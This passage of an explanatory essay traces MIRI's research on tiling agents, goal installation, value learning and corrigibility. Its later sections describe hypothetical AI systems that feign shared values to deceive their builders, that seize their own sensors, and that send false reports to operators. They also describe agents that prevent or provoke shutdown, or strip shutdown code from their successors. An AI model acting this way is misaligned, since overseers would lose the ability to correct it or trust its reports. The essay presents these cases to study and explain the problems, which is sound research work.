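The assumptions are demanding, and Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. They also assume that each self-modification fixes exactly one later choice, works with certainty and cannot force another self-modification. They expect that this condition can be relaxed, but not completely if the agent has to learn from experience, because an agent that changes itself permanently will not have seen all the consequences after any finite time.

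The third step is the most questionable. It assumes that the robot values its evening choice at least as highly as if it had already found the best ford. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. An ordinary reasoner might fear that it will miscalculate in the evening, which would be a good reason to solder the circuits now. This assumption rules out one of the main reasons an agent might distrust itself.

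### Putting the two halves together

Logical induction seems suited to replacing that assumption because it describes a reasoner that has not finished its calculations, but it works poorly with UDT. An updateless agent judges its actions by its earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities are close to arbitrary.

Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts as if it had updated unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor asks what the agent would do *given those tosses*, the agent should use them too, and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. At 95 per cent heads, paying would lose $4.50 on average. But if the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent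 should ignore the ones it saw and pay. Nobody has yet shown how to get this behaviour when the new information comes from further thinking rather than observation.

Another problem is that a policy for such an agent has to respond to its whole state of belief, but a sentence describing all its current probabilities is far longer than any sentence to which it has assigned a probability. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat added rules for these long sentences so that the agent can treat each change of mind as an ordinary update on evidence. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier combined a version of UDT with logical induction, but this did not produce a tiling theorem.

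Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), his 2025 paper *Communication & Trust* no longer treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work. Instead, the agent estimates that every action has some chance of disrupting its computation. Demski called this an incremental improvement, and it brings the model closer to the naturalistic principle.

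An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, addresses the third step. The proof uses faith in joint argmax only once, and any error there carries through the remaining steps without growing. If the robot undervalues its evening choice by at most $3, it can prefer soldering by at most $3. The manuscript then argues that if an agent faces the same decisions repeatedly, its average error shrinks to zero.

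This requires extra conditions. One version assumes that what the agent does in one situation tells it nothing about what it will do in another. Another drops that assumption but has the agent try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely. That may be acceptable for choosing where to ford a river, but it is much less attractive if one of the combinations is catastrophic. An average that shrinks to zero still allows occasional large mistakes.

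Demski now prefers this approach to the proof-based one. In the comments on his 2024 post, he wrote that he had lost interest in Löbian tiling because probabilistic results could be strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also thought it was better to prove properties of the whole system than to prove a safety condition for every action. But he knew of nobody else from the earlier tiling research who was still working on it, and he expected it would take a long time for the results to become realistic enough to offer practical advice.

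No one has extended these theorems to the systems that AI companies now build. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that cites the 2013 tiling paper, leaves open whether authorised goals and constraints would persist when language-model systems repeatedly revise the mechanism that improves them. It reports experiments in which alignment-related results shifted after a limited number of updates.

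Demski has since moved towards a model that he considers somewhat closer to the work of leading AI companies. In his MATS research profile, *Abram Demski*, he describes using two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI. Both update on what they learn, and he wants to know when one should trust the other.

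## What do the tiling results assume and guarantee about the goal?

All these results begin with an agent that already has a goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper opens by supposing that a sufficiently intelligent agent has one, and considers how it might build another agent that shares it. Their road example takes it as given that you want a road to a city, and you consider giving yourself stronger arms to lift the paving stones. Demski's summary in *Seeking Collaborators*, eleven years later, has the same starting point. It concerns whether properties that the agent and its successor both already have will survive.

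The results also guarantee less than "keeping a goal" suggests. The 2013 and 2014 proofs show that an agent can approve a successor much like itself, but not that it will reject other kinds of successors, some of which would serve the goal badly.

### A goal written into the decision rule

The goal of the agent A1 and its successor A0 is a formula, G, in their decision rule. Each agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action either makes G true or changes nothing important. A0 has this goal simply because G appears in its rule, so A1 can check that they share the goal by reading A0's program and finding G there.

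In a sense, every agent in the series installs a goal in the next one by copying it. Soares's work on causal graphs allows for accidents in which the chosen program fails to end up in the successor. His model does not include the case where the program arrives intact but pursues a different goal. Human programmers could install the goal in the first agent by the same method if they had the formula. Getting the system to acquire its goal is therefore trivial in this design, and any difficulty in installing a goal must lie in writing it down.

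Writing down the goal takes more than the formula G, because the axioms of T determine what G's symbols refer to. In the register task this is easy, since a few axioms can describe two storage cells. A goal about roads is harder, because someone has to supply axioms about what counts as a road. Suppose an axiom states that there is a road wherever a satellite photograph shows a long grey strip. The agent can then prove that painting a grey strip across a marsh makes G true. Its successors can verify the proof, and after a thousand rewrites the newest version will still be painting strips across marshes, which meets the standard of the tiling results.

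Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did study one part of the connection between beliefs and the world. A successor with sensors will learn things its parent did not know when building it. The parent can't practically check that the successor would act well under every possible combination of readings, because even thirty on-off sensors have more than a billion combinations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff instead wanted the parent to believe that whatever the successor comes to believe about its surroundings is true.

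To state this exactly, the parent has to distinguish the road, its own symbol for the road and the successor's symbol for the road, and know that the two symbols match. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did this with set theory, using a special term for the real environment. But each parent then needed a stronger set theory than its successor, which brought back the descending chain. They thought parametric polymorphism would probably fix this but had not written out a proof. Even a complete solution would only preserve a correct connection between symbol and road from parent to successor. If the first agent's symbol for "road" actually refers to grey strips, its successors' symbols will too.

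### Barnacles

Even if G is the right formula and the axioms are true, a parent that wants G can approve a successor that wants both G and some further condition B. The successor acts only when it can prove that both will hold, which includes proving G, so it meets the parent's rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff compared such additions to barnacles collecting on a ship's hull.

The register task shows how barnacles can ruin an easy job. The agent earns $20 for writing 2 in one register and 6 in the other. The example ignores the Löbian obstacle and assumes that the agent builds the first successor that passes its test.

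1. The agent wants G. Someone proposes a successor that wants G and also wants the larger number in the first register. Anything this successor does will satisfy G, so the agent approves it.
2. The new agent could still write 6 and 2. It receives a proposal for a successor that wants everything it wants, and also wants the number in the first register to be below 5. Again, anything this successor does will satisfy its parent's goal, so it passes.
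3. The last agent needs a first number that is both the larger of the two and below 5. Only 6 and 2 meet the earlier conditions, and 6 is too big. The agent can never prove that an action achieves its goal, so it leaves the registers alone and earns nothing.

Both approvals were correct under the rule, and no agent risked the $1,000 penalty. But the original agent could have earned $20 by writing two numbers.

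Barnacles, the accidental additions to a goal, are also hard to remove. The second agent in the series could not build a successor that wants only G, because that successor might write 2 and 6, which puts the smaller number first. The rule lets a goal become narrower but not wider again, so it protects an accidental addition as much as the part the designers intended.

Even a successor that does nothing passes the test, because the rule permits any action that changes nothing important. An agent is therefore free to abandon its goal as long as it does no damage. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a reader objected that the rule gave an agent no reason not to destroy itself. Yudkowsky replied that permitting suicide was a different issue from an agent having to destroy itself because it cannot trust its future decisions. He credited parametric polymorphism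 with removing an agent's distrust of its offspring, and said that work on reflective and naturalistic trust was still going on.

Barnacles arise partly because the agent has no decision rule for comparing its options. An agent that compared them would avoid this particular problem. If it expected $20 from a successor that wants only G and nothing from one with two barnacles, it would build the first. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent chooses this way, which is why it makes only harmless changes. But that agent can work out the value of every option, which no real machine can do.

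### Why not hard-wire the goal?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argued that putting the goal in a part of the program that the agent cannot change would not be enough, because the rest of the system also has to keep interpreting the goal in the same way.

Suppose the locked part contains the instruction "make the total length of the roads on the map as large as possible". The agent then improves its mapping software, and the new version marks dry riverbeds as roads. The instruction has not changed, but the agent now has a reason to drain rivers, because it was free to rewrite the software that determines what counts as a road.

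One reader of the draft proposed locking more of the system. Its methods of thinking and deciding would never change, the goal would be part of the deciding method, and only a store of beliefs could grow. But the reader saw that the goal makes sense only in the context of certain beliefs, and those can change. (MIRI later treated goals that break when an AI's model of the world changes as a separate research problem.) The reader also suspected that restrictions tight enough to stop an AI from damaging itself might stop it from becoming very intelligent.

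Locking an agent's goal also fails for a reason connected with the naturalistic principle, which says that an agent should treat itself as part of the world. A road-building agent that cannot edit its own goal can still build a separate digging machine and give it any goal that seems useful. If the machine is faster and smarter than the agent, the machine's goal soon matters more than the locked one. The designers could forbid the agent to build such machines, but they would then need to define which machines count, because the agent still needs tools to build roads.

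Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be as free as possible to change itself while still knowing that it was sane and stable. He told a reader in the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that small changes should need only small amounts of checking, and that every special case or forbidden change would reduce this freedom. A goal would then last because the agent's reasoning supported it at each step. This plan is more ambitious than locking the goal in place, and the barnacles show that the 2013 rule did not achieve it.

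Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used the argument against hard-wiring to explain why a goal might not last, but it is also a reason why writing a goal into a program might fail to install it. If a stored formula depends on the surrounding software for its meaning, it does so from the day the programmers type it in. The mapping software might mark riverbeds as roads from the start. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's formalism does not show this difficulty because its axioms fix what G refers to from the beginning.

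### Satisficing, maximizing and meliorizing

The last technical section of the 2013 paper is about how an agent with limited computing power should pursue a goal that it can meet to different degrees. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered three rules and found none suitable.

A *maximizer* chooses the option with the highest expected utility. This is the standard model of a rational agent, but it requires evaluating every option, which is impossible in all but trivial situations.

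A *satisficer* accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold. A real machine could follow this rule because it can stop searching as soon as it finds such an option. However, the rule permits great waste. In the paper's example, the threshold is 2 × 10^15 and the agent finds an action that is certain to yield 10^16. It may then take that action with 30 per cent probability, do nothing with 60 per cent probability, and destroy 10^16 units of utility with 10 per cent probability. The expected utility is 0.3 × 10^16 − 0.1 × 10^16 = 2 × 10^15, which meets the threshold.

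Satisficers may also build maximizers, a weakness that matters more for keeping a goal. Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan that it expects to produce at least 90 kilometres of road. It could build another satisficer, which it expects to produce 95 kilometres, or a maximizer, which it expects to produce 150. Both meet the threshold, so it might build either. The entry *reflective stability* on the forum LessWrong calls a satisficer "reflectively consistent" because it will approve another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it may also approve a maximizer. By contrast, an agent that values only paperclips is reflectively stable in what it values, since it tries to build only agents that value paperclips.

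In the road example, whichever successor the agent builds has the same utility function, measured in kilometres of road. But someone who chose a satisficer because it would stop at a reasonable amount of road has lost the feature they wanted. Preserving a utility function does not preserve how hard the agent pursues it, and most of the harm people fear from a road-building AI depends on how hard it tries.

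*Other-izing (wanted: new optimization idiom)*, on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote many articles on alignment, adds that besides rewriting itself, a satisficer could lose its moderation by creating a mechanism that is not a satisficer, either inside its own program or in its surroundings. A machine it builds in its surroundings could be a maximizer even if the satisficer itself never changes.

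A *meliorizer*, the paper's word for an agent that follows the third rule, replaces its current plan only with a better one. It need not look at every option and it never knowingly gives up utility, so it avoids the worst faults of the other two rules. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give an example of how it can still fail badly. An asteroid is about to kall all seven billion people on Earth, and the AI that should save them starts with a plan to do nothing. The first alternative it considers would save 1,000 people and then shut the AI down. That is better than saving nobody, so the AI adopts the plan and shuts down, and everyone else dies.

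The AI erred by comparing the new plan only with its current one and ignoring what a longer search might find. If further search had even a one-in-a-million chance of finding a way to save everyone, it was worth an expected 7,000 lives. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine takes further search into account, but Yudkowsky thought its rule was underspecified and did not count it as a solution.

Several of the later tiling results are about meliorizers, agents that guarantee only a result no worse than a default. Fallenstein and Soares's agents, which have default policies, are meliorizers, and Soares presented his causal-graph result as a simpler set of conditions for building "a tiling meliorizer". If the default is to let the asteroid hit, a successor that saves 1,000 people and switches itself off meets the guarantee.

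A meliorizer can even accept a successor with extra goals, as long as the successor improves on its current plan. Suppose a road builder expects to build 100 kilometres under its current plan. Someone proposes a faster successor that would build 120 kilometres but also insists on putting a statue at every bend. The agent accepts, although an equally fast successor without the statue goal would have built 150.

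The paper ends by admitting that its authors did not know, even at the most general level, how a bounded agent that reasons with probabilities should pursue its goals. Yudkowsky said in the announcement's comments that they had not solved even part of this problem. Arbital still describes it as open. The solution sought there is an "other-izer", a rule that would suit an agent with limited resources and that the agent would approve in its successors. Preferably, the agent would also not replace the rule with another, and ideally designers could adjust how strongly the agent optimizes.

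### Simplification or omission?

The paper can be read as the work of people who thought that keeping a goal was a deep, unsolved problem and who ignored the problem of installing one. The discussion below *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* strongly supports the part about keeping. Yudkowsky expected failures of self-reference in general to destroy whole worlds, because they would make an AI's goals unstable when it modified itself, though he did not think Löb's theorem itself was a leading danger. He listed three problems that the paper had made precise, all of which concern agents that already have their goals: the limits on what a theory can believe about its own proofs, the difficulty of trust between agents that use probabilities, and the lack of a good decision rule for bounded agents.

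Fallenstein argued in the same discussion that solving the Löbian obstacle in some way was probably necessary for a safe AI, but only possibly helpful for building a powerful one. In one scenario, which Fallenstein considered unlikely, an AI's goals keep breaking down as it rewrites itself, and its operators have to repair it every 50,000 rewrites. Eventually the AI solves the problem of self-trust without their help, and whatever goals it has at that moment stay stable through a billion further rewrites. Survival in this scenario depends on the AI keeping its intended goal, but the danger also depends on the AI having the wrong goal when the goal becomes permanent.

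Another exchange came close to the question of how to install a goal. The mathematician Jonah Sinick wrote that to get a Friendly AI, it was enough to start with a good goal system and make sure it stayed fairly stable. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could take the stability for granted, but he did not comment on how to start with a good goal system. His silence is only weak evidence about whether he thought that step was hard, because Sinick was challenging the need for the tiling work and had not suggested that a good goal system would be easy to get.

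The paper's stated purpose suggests that the simplification was deliberate. A footnote explains, as Yudkowsky also did to Sinick, that the aim was to begin on the problem of a decision rule that reproduces itself stably, "by inventing a simple formalism and confronting a crisp difficulty". He said this did not mean that the difficulty would block AI or that the formalism would suit a real AI. Researchers who want to isolate one problem have good reason to assume that the others are solved.

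Yudkowsky's other comments fit this account. He said he would welcome a paper about an economy that builds another economy while all its prices still derive from a fixed set of prices for things valuable in themselves. He called this a different angle on preserving goals, and that paper too would take the original values as given. He also hoped someone would list five key properties that the tiling design lacks, and insisted that such a response would be an intended benefit of publishing the design.

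He also knew that connecting a goal's formula to what it is supposed to refer to in the world was a problem. In June 2013 he complained that AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, might seize control of its own reward signal, and that its utility function could refer only to what its sensors report, not to the world outside. His four-part list from 2005 had already made translating a human intention into an invariant a separate task.

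Still, when Yudkowsky announced the draft, the simplifications he pointed out were that it used logic instead of probability and assumed unlimited computing power. He did not mention that it also took the goal as ready-made. We can see from the agenda why the paper could leave out installing the goal, but not how hard he thought that was. The mathematics cannot settle the question either, because it would be the same whether he thought installation was easy or nearly impossible.

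An agent of this kind pursues G as soon as someone writes G into its rule and supplies true axioms about what G means, so the remaining difficulty is finding the right formula and axioms. Getting the agent to pursue a formula its makers already have takes no further work in the formalism. That problem is closer to what Soares later meant by aiming cognition at anything at all, and the design suggests its authors would have had to set it aside.

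## Where did MIRI's research agenda place the difficulty of getting a goal into an AI?

In *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), a short summary of MIRI's basic views, Yudkowsky compared getting an AI's goal right with keeping it stable, a month before he posted the tiling draft. MIRI worried less about malicious builders than about the fact that nobody knew how to make a self-modifying AI with "known, stable preferences". Preferences are known only if the makers installed the goal they intended, and stable only if the AI keeps that goal.

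Two of the five theses concern human values. One is that they are *complex*. Even an idealized version has a high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that the shortest program that describes it is long. A superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would therefore do nothing that people consider worthwhile. The other is that values are *fragile*, so an AI with 90 per cent of them might secure almost none of what people care about. Yudkowsky imagined an alien species that shared almost all human values but was much less prone to boredom. It might spend most of its computing power replaying a single excellent experience, with slightly different pixel colours each time.

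A complex and fragile goal is hard to write down, even for people who agree on it. Yudkowsky's remedy was *indirect normativity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for having an AI work out what is right, for example by studying how people make decisions and idealizing the process. If two teams both got this method right, it would matter little which team had kinder researchers. The builders' choice of goal then matters less, and most of the difficulty lies in making the AI carry out the method faithfully.

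Yudkowsky then wrote that a Friendly AI takes a lot of work and cleverness "to get the goal system right" and that, "probably more importantly", the rest of the AI has to be clean enough for the goal to survive a billion self-modifications. He feared that an AI might start improving itself by crude methods such as genetic algorithms, which make random changes to a program and keep the ones that score well on a test. Such methods do not preserve a goal. Needing a cleaner design would put a careful team at a disadvantage against a careless competitor.

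In a May 2013 post, Yudkowsky ranked keeping a goal above getting it right, though he hedged and was comparing their importance, not their difficulty. "Get the goal system right" could mean choosing the goal, writing it down, making the AI acquire it, or all three. The post is therefore poor evidence that he already saw installing a goal as most of the problem. But he evidently didn't think it was easy, because he listed both indirect normativity and stable self-improvement as things nobody could describe how to do, even with infinite computing power.

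### How the agenda divided the work

The technical agenda of December 2014, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), is more systematic, with one part for each of its three challenges: reliable pursuit of goals, tolerance of human error, and beneficial goals. A revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), kept the original report number and came out as a book chapter in 2017. Both versions cover the same six topics and list the same 15 open problems.

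| Part | Topics | Open problems | Pages, original | Pages, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly reliable agent designs | Realistic world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection | 8 | 2–8 | 3–8 |
| Error-tolerant agent designs | Corrigibility | 3 | 8–9 | 8–9 |
| Value learning, later renamed value specification | Value learning | 4 | 9–10 | 9–11 |

The six supporting papers MIRI listed with the agenda divide the same way, with four on reliable agent designs and one on each of the other two parts.

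Keeping a goal takes up less of the agenda than a reader of the tiling papers might expect. Only two of the 15 problems are directly about trusting successors: Vingean reflection, which means reasoning about a smarter agent whose actions one cannot predict, and the Löbian obstacle. Choosing a goal takes up even less. It appears as "normative uncertainty", or what to do when you are unsure what you ought to do, which Soares and Fallenstein classed as a philosophical problem rather than a technical one. Installing a goal is harder to count because the agenda splits it between value learning and, as the diamond example below shows, reliable agent designs.

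We can't infer from these numbers which problem MIRI thought was hardest, because Soares and Fallenstein did not choose their topics by difficulty. They chose problems that mattered for alignment in particular, that people could make progress on at once, that few others were studying, and that nobody could safely hand over to a future AI. For example, they considered program verification crucial but left it out because many researchers were already working on it. They called a solution to value learning "vital", but they could review only attempts to start making progress on it.

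Luke Muehlhauser (2015), then MIRI's executive director, gave the agenda a different emphasis in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*. He introduced it to readers of the Future of Life Institute's website with two example problems, corrigibility and value learning, which are the subjects of the agenda's two shorter parts. He also explained why such work could not wait for smarter machines. An AI has a reason to improve its eyesight whatever its goal, but if its makers have specified its preferences wrongly, it may never have a reason to correct those preferences.

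Soares and Fallenstein expected readers to ask why so much of the agenda was about decision theory and logical uncertainty rather than values. They answered with Yudkowsky's 2013 comparison to chess. A programmer who has never thought of searching through a tree of moves cannot judge whether a shortcut is any good, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted concepts like tree search for agents in general. This explains why they started with reliable reasoning, but it doesn't mean they thought goals were easier.

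### "Aligned with some end goal"

Soares and Fallenstein's revisions bear on the dispute because several of them change how the agenda describes an AI's relation to its goal.

| Subject | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture they were looking for | "alignable in the first place" | "can at least be aligned with some end goal" |
| What the system's effects depend on | whether it "is given appropriate goals" | whether it "is pursuing appropriate goals" |
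| What it takes besides understanding the intended goals | the system must be "explicitly constructed to pursue them" | it must "somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them" |

The revised description of the architecture comes close to Soares's later claim about pointing an AI at anything at all. It separates being able to align a system with *some* goal from aligning it with a good one, and makes the former a large part of the agenda. The earlier phrase "alignable in the first place" already implies this idea. The change from "given" to "pursuing" also matters, because an AI can be given a goal and not pursue it. By adding "somehow", Soares and Fallenstein may have been admitting that nobody knew how to bring this about. But they did not explain these small edits, and some may have been purely stylistic.

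The description also differs from the research listed under it. The decision theory problem, for instance, is to find a procedure that identifies an agent's best action "with respect to a given set of preferences". The work on logical uncertainty is about reasoning well when there is no time to work out every consequence of what one knows. Both belong under the heading because an agent that does badly at either will not reliably achieve any goal, but neither is about how the preferences get into the agent. Like the tiling papers, most of the research on reliable agents starts with the preferences already in place.

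### The diamond maximizer

The exception is a problem that Soares and Fallenstein illustrated with a *diamond maximizer*, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to produce as much diamond as possible. The example removes the problem of choosing a goal, because we can define diamond as carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms, without settling any ethical question. If it is still hard to build an AI that pursues this goal, the difficulty cannot come from the complexity of human values.

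The obvious method is to reward the AI when its sensors detect diamond. Soares and Fallenstein worried, as Yudkowsky had about AIXI, that a very capable agent would probably seize control of its sensors. For example, it could put a photograph of a diamond in front of its camera. Punishing it for such tricks would only give it a reason to hide them until it was powerful enough not to care.

The goal therefore has to refer to the world rather than to the AI's observations. But the AI knows the world only through a model it has built. That model could be any computer program that predicts what the AI will see, and nothing in it has to be labeled "carbon". The programmers have to find the part of the model that corresponds to carbon atoms, and the correspondence has to survive when the AI improves the model. Soares and Fallenstein called this problem *ontology identification*. A model's *ontology*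 is the set of basic things it contains.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, described how an attempt to give an AI the goal of producing diamond could go wrong. Suppose the programmers and the AI both begin with a model of physics in which atoms are the basic objects. The programmers show the AI many possible outcomes, each labelled with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds the atoms in the AI's model, so that the AI can rate new outcomes in the same way. This works until the AI discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its improved model has no basic objects called atoms, so the tool finds none, and the AI rates every outcome as containing no diamond.

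The AI keeps acting. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure of the new physics, gives the old physics the remaining 0.1 per cent, and is choosing between running a diamond factory and searching the universe for "real", indivisible carbon atoms. If the new physics is right, the tool scores both plans at 0. If the old physics is right, it scores the factory at 1,000 and the search at 5,000. The expected scores are 1 and 5, so the AI closes the factory and goes looking for atoms that almost certainly don't exist.

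We would like the AI to work out that its makers meant a nucleus with six protons when they said carbon. Soares suggested that whenever the AI finds a better model, it might go back to its training data and work out again what the labels referred to. He thought this approach was promising but that stating it formally would require new ideas. People usually think about rings and furniture rather than particles, so he suspected that a solution would also require models that describe the world at several levels at once.

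This failure could be classed as a failure to install the goal or a failure to keep it. The goal was correct when the programmers wrote it, which suggests that the AI failed to keep it. But the AI only learned some physics; it did not rewrite its goal or build a bad successor. The programmers' method of connecting the goal to the world worked for just one model, which suggests that they never fully installed the goal. Either way, the example is good evidence that MIRI's researchers saw a serious difficulty, unrelated to Löb's theorem, in aiming an AI at a simple, uncontroversial target.

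But the diamond maximizer in Soares's example is already designed to rate outcomes and choose the action with the best-rated result. If somebody supplied ratings that tracked diamond correctly through every change in the AI's model of physics, the AI would make diamond. So the example shows that connecting the goal to the world is hard, but assumes that the goal, once connected, will govern what the AI does.

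### Understanding a goal without adopting it

In *The Value Learning Problem*, which MIRI released in January 2015 as the last of the six supporting papers, Soares argued that making an AI smart enough to work out what its makers meant would not by itself solve the problem. His example was a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer. It might steal resources, damage the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnap people for experiments, even though it fully understood that its operators wanted a cure without any of that.

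Soares compared such a system to people who learn about evolution. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, but people who discover this keep their existing preferences and don't conclude that contraception is wrong. Soares inferred that a system must not only understand its makers' intentions but also "be purposefully constructed to pursue them". Yudkowsky made a similar point that month in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He argued that intelligence alone does not prevent bad outcomes, and used the term *value loading* for the problem of getting the intended values into an AI's goals rather than its beliefs. He wrote that it would make little difference whether nice or bad people built the first advanced AI if even the nice ones didn't know how to make a nice AI.

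In this argument, the difficulty lies in installing a goal. The operators have chosen a goal, and the AI has accurate beliefs about their choice, but it pursues a different one. The comparison with evolution suggests how this can happen without anyone writing down the wrong goal, since natural selection favoured reproduction but produced creatures that want other things.

Most of *The Value Learning Problem*, however, is about what the AI's goal should contain. Soares began with simple formulas, such as one Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001. Hibbard wanted to train a system to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language, then build an AI that would produce as much recognized happiness as possible. Soares argued that such an AI would make enormous numbers of cheap animatronic figures with happy faces. In ordinary life, the number, size and moral worth of smiling, human-shaped objects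 are correlated, because nearly all such objects are people about two metres tall. Hibbard's formula rewards only the number, so the AI would make as many as possible and let size and moral worth fall. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

In Soares's view, forbidding particular tricks would not help much, because the AI would still be trying to maximize the number and would turn to the nearest method its makers forgot to forbid. If the rules require real people, the AI can drug them, and if the rules also prohibit drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly.

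Soares preferred to have the AI learn values from examples, much as programmers train a system to recognize cats because they can't write down what a cat looks like. But the examples may leave out something that people find too obvious to mention. A training set of happy and suffering people might contain no happy-looking machines, and the simplest rule that fits it would count such machines as happy people. The AI should therefore notice what its examples leave open and ask the programmers about it. But it might spend weeks asking about irrelevant details such as wind patterns and elevation, and the programmers might lose interest before it asked whether people need brains.

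A more ambitious design would model its operators, infer what they want and act on it. Soares pointed out that such a system might find it easiest to change what they want, and that it could also satisfy them with false reports. In one example, an operator asks the system to hide a friend who is in danger. The system abandons the friend, spends the money it saved on improving the operator's life, and reports that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may prefer this to an honest rescue. Soares thought the ability to act on people's intentions was critical in the long run, but that immediate progress on it would be hard. This supports the explanation that the agenda's part on value learning was short because researchers could not yet do much about it.

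Choosing a goal is also hard because the operators may not know what they want. Soares considered having an AI predict what they would decide after hearing many moral arguments, but a superintelligent search for persuasive arguments might find invalid ones that persuade people anyway. He discussed this only briefly, and left the question of whose interests should count to philosophy. He concluded that other precautions are meant to prevent disaster, while value learning "could enable success".

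### Why a stable goal can be dangerous

Like the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, an AI that learns values may have reason to stop learning them. In Soares's example, the AI values happy-looking machines and can predict that more training would make it build fewer of them, so it may remove the part of itself that learns.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied the general form of this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), which MIRI had announced in October 2014. They call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. An ordinary maximizer of a utility function U will not cooperate, even if it knows its creators meant to give it a different function, because it evaluates the correction by U.

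The creature bulldozes villages because its builder forgot to mention them. If it can build 100 kilometres of road that way and only 80 by going around the villages, it will refuse correction. If the builder is still strong enough to force a correction, the creature can pretend to care about villages until it no longer has to. It knows exactly what the builder wanted, which makes it better at deceiving the builder.

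The creature is dangerous because it keeps its goal so well. If the builder had installed the right goal, the same resistance would protect the villages from anyone who wanted to change the goal. Stability is therefore valuable only if the builder has installed the right goal or the agent still accepts correction. Soares and colleagues assumed that programmers were unlikely to specify a complex goal perfectly on their first attempt. They thought that being unable to make an agent corrigible was reason enough to abandon a whole project.

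Soares and colleagues also doubted that penalties for deception would work. An agent with such a penalty still has a reason to mislead its programmers, so it will look for ways of influencing them that don't meet the definition of deception. They compared adding the penalty to discovering that a toaster burns bread and attaching a refrigerator to counteract the heating coil. Making the agent uncertain about its goal isn't enough either. An agent that wants to maximize human satisfaction, but isn't sure what satisfies people, has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. It will still resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it from drugging people.

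To make the problem precise, they considered an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent this.
3. It does not try to cause it.
4. It builds only successors that also obey the button.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Conditions 2 and 3 are in tension. Suppose the agent gets 10 units of utility from its normal work if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will. The agent can give up 1 unit to influence the programmers, either reducing the chance of a press to 10 per cent or raising it to 90 per cent. Its choice depends on how much utility it gets for shutting down.

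| Utility of shutting down | Work normally | Prevent a press | Provoke a press | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | Prevent |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 | Provoke |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Work normally |

Soares and colleagues proved that if an agent can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, even at some loss of utility, it will prefer doing so to working normally whenever the utility of shutting down is low enough. Likewise, if it can cause the button to be pressed, it will prefer doing that when the utility of shutting down is high enough. It may even deliberately do something harmful to frighten its programmers into switching it off. The agent behaves well when shutting down and working normally have exactly the same utility, because then it gains nothing by influencing the programmers.

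Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, developed a general technique for making agents indifferent in this way. A version that Yudkowsky described in 2016 automatically adjusts the utility of shutting down so that it always equals that of the best normal plan. But the resulting agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. It does not interfere with the programmers, but it has no incentive to preserve the button. It may violate condition 4 by rewriting itself without the code that responds to the button, or by building assistants that ignore the button.

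Corrigibility thus has its own tiling problem. The designers want the agent to be willing to change its goal, and to stay willing through every rewrite. An agent with an ordinary goal has a reason to preserve that goal but none to preserve a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five conditions.

### Strawberries and brooms

By 2016 MIRI's researchers were talking more often about simple tasks. MIRI's second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), focused on the difficulty of specifying the right kind of objective and of avoiding harm when the objective does not quite match what the designers intended, rather than the difficulty of keeping a goal through self-modification.

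In May 2016, Yudkowsky gave a talk at Stanford University on why alignment is hard. The abstract of *The AI Alignment Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) contrasted Isaac Asimov's law against harming people with a much smaller challenge: if you could formally specify the preferences of an arbitrarily powerful agent, could you get it to move one strawberry onto a plate safely? Like the diamond maximizer, the strawberry task removes nearly all the difficulty of choosing a goal. But the question also assumes that the agent will adopt whatever preferences the programmer specifies, so the remaining difficulty is finding a specification that leads to the right behaviour.

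The transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, works through a similar task, based on the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*. A robot gets a utility of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. It floods the workshop, partly because its utility function does not mention floods and partly because it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. It can always raise the probability a little by pouring in more water.

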